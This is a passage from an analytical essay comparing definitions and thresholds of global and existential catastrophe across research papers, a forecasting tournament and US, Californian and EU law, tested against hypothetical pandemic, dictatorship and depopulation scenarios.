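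The International AI Safety Report 2026, which summarises research for governments, likewise describes the most severe outcomes in words. It discusses scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems and cannot easily regain it, with possible results as severe as human extinction, but gives no death toll at which such a loss of control would become catastrophic.

| Definition | What counts | Threshold | Time limit | Does permanence matter? |
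|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe, Bostrom and Cirkovic | Deaths or economic damage | Somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million deaths, or $10 billion and $10 trillion | None | No |
| Global decimation, Kemp and colleagues | Population lost, and disruption of critical systems | 10% or more | Years or decades | No |
| Global catastrophe, Kemp and colleagues | The same | 25% | Years or decades | No |
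| Catastrophe trajectory, Baum and colleagues | Extinction, or loss of farming or industry | No number | None | Yes, in sorting the outcomes |
| Catastrophe, 2022 tournament | Deaths | More than 10% of humans | Five years | No |
| Extinction, 2022 tournament | Survivors | Fewer than 5,000 | By 2030, 2050 or 2100 | No |
| Global catastrophic risk, US Act of 2022 | Harm to human civilisation | "Significantly" | None in the definition | No |
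| Existential risk, US Act of 2022 | Human extinction | Everyone | None in the definition | Only because extinction is permanent |
| Catastrophic risk, California | Deaths and serious injuries, or property damage | More than 50 people or $1 billion | A single incident | No |
| Systemic risk, EU | Effects on the market, health, safety, rights or society | "Significant" impact on the market | None | No |

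### A pandemic, a dictatorship and an empty nursery

Suppose a new virus kills exactly 10 per cent of humanity in two years, and population and living standards recover within half a century. The death toll of 800 million is eighty times the threshold set by Bostrom and Cirkovic. Kemp and colleagues would call the pandemic a decimation if food supplies or other critical systems also broke down, but not a global catastrophe. It would fall just short of the tournament's definition, which requires *more* than 10 per cent. California's law would cover it only if an advanced AI model had contributed in one of the specified ways, such as by helping somebody make the virus, so a natural pandemic would be excluded whatever its death toll.

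Suppose a world dictatorship takes power permanently without killing anyone or damaging any property. None of the numerical thresholds applies, but some verbal definitions do or might. Bostrom and Cirkovic include "worldwide tyrannies" among their examples, so the regime meets their loose definition but not their figures. It might count as a setback to human civilisation under the US Act. If the dictators relied on AI for surveillance, European regulators could point to its effects on fundamental rights. A graph like those Baum and colleagues draw would clearly show the change if it plotted freedom, but would not show it at all if it plotted population.

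In the last case, people have fewer and fewer children until births reach zero, everyone lives out a normal life, and the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year. Nobody dies early, so this is not a catastrophe by the tournament's definition. It is not an extinction by 2100 either, because nearly four billion people would still be alive then. The population would take about 1,400 years to fall below 5,000. Under the US Act it is an existential risk because it ends in human extinction, but it would barely show up in the officials' thirty-year assessment.

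*Climate Endgame* allows the loss to occur over "decades", and a population that shrinks by 1 per cent a year loses a quarter of its members in 29 years. This peaceful decline would be a global catastrophe if "loss" includes people whom nobody replaced and if the shortage of workers severely disrupted the food supply. It would not be one if "loss" means deaths from a disaster, which is probably what the authors meant, since they were writing about climate change.

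Of these three events, the pandemic comes closest to meeting most of the numerical thresholds, but it is the only one that is not an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's 2013 definition. The thresholds measure how many people die quickly, while his definition concerns what humanity permanently loses. Mass death and permanent loss often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

### The values inside a number

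Choosing a threshold such as 10 per cent involves several value judgements, including whose deaths count. Bostrom and Cirkovic say that the scope of a risk depends on how many people "and other morally relevant beings" it affects, yet their reference points count only human deaths. The numerical thresholds also count the death of a child the same as that of someone aged ninety, and they leave out people who will never be born. A percentage also makes the severity of a disaster depend on the size of the population. In a world of sixteen billion people, a disaster that killed 1.5 billion would fall short of 10 per cent, although the same disaster today would kill nearly a fifth of humanity. The murder of an entire people of three million would reach neither 10 per cent nor 10 million, however much someone thought the world had lost with them.

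Thresholds that count either deaths or financial damage also imply a ratio between the two. The ratio is $1 million per death at both of Bostrom and Cirkovic's reference points, and $20 million per death or serious injury in California's threshold. Nobody proposed these ratios as the price of a life, but they determine how large a purely financial disaster has to be before it is classed with a deadly one. Counting property also gives more weight to people who own more of it. If an incident destroys everything that a million poor farmers own, at $500 each, the damage is $500 million, which is below California's threshold. The loss of a few hundred expensive buildings might exceed it. California's threshold also doesn't combine the two kinds of harm, so an incident that killed 40 people and did $900 million of damage would not meet it.

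Death counts leave out other harms. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that illness and cultural and economic losses also need consideration. The tournament's definition of catastrophe would exclude a virus that permanently blinded everyone but killed fewer than a tenth of them over the next five years. California lawmakers included serious injuries, which would cover this case, but not the loss of political freedom.

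Defenders of numerical thresholds can accept all this. They might reply that every definition involves choices, and that these choices are at least easy to see. Someone who thinks 10 per cent is too high can propose 5. Forecasters can answer the question for both thresholds, and readers can use whichever answer they need. Differences in what people mean by "potential" are much harder to notice, as the earlier example of the panel that reported an 8 per cent risk shows.

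People can also accept the same threshold for different reasons. A totalist may care about disasters that kill a tenth of humanity because they could weaken civilisation and make extinction more likely later. Someone who thinks only existing people matter will care because 800 million of them would die. A finance minister may be thinking mainly about trade. All three can use the same forecast without agreeing on why such disasters matter.

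This is a good reason to use thresholds in forecasts and laws, but not to substitute them for a definition of existential catastrophe. Readers can easily miss what a threshold leaves out. Someone reading "more than 10 per cent of humans die within five years" can dispute the 10 per cent, but nothing in the wording would remind her to ask about dictatorships. People can also agree on which events to forecast and still disagree about which matter most.

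The tournament's superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as one caused by AI. But when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share. When asked how to spend $50 billion if nothing had yet been spent on the risks, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first in their final answers. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded given current spending. Some may also have cared more about extinction than about the death of a tenth of humanity, but we can't tell how many from the forecasts alone.
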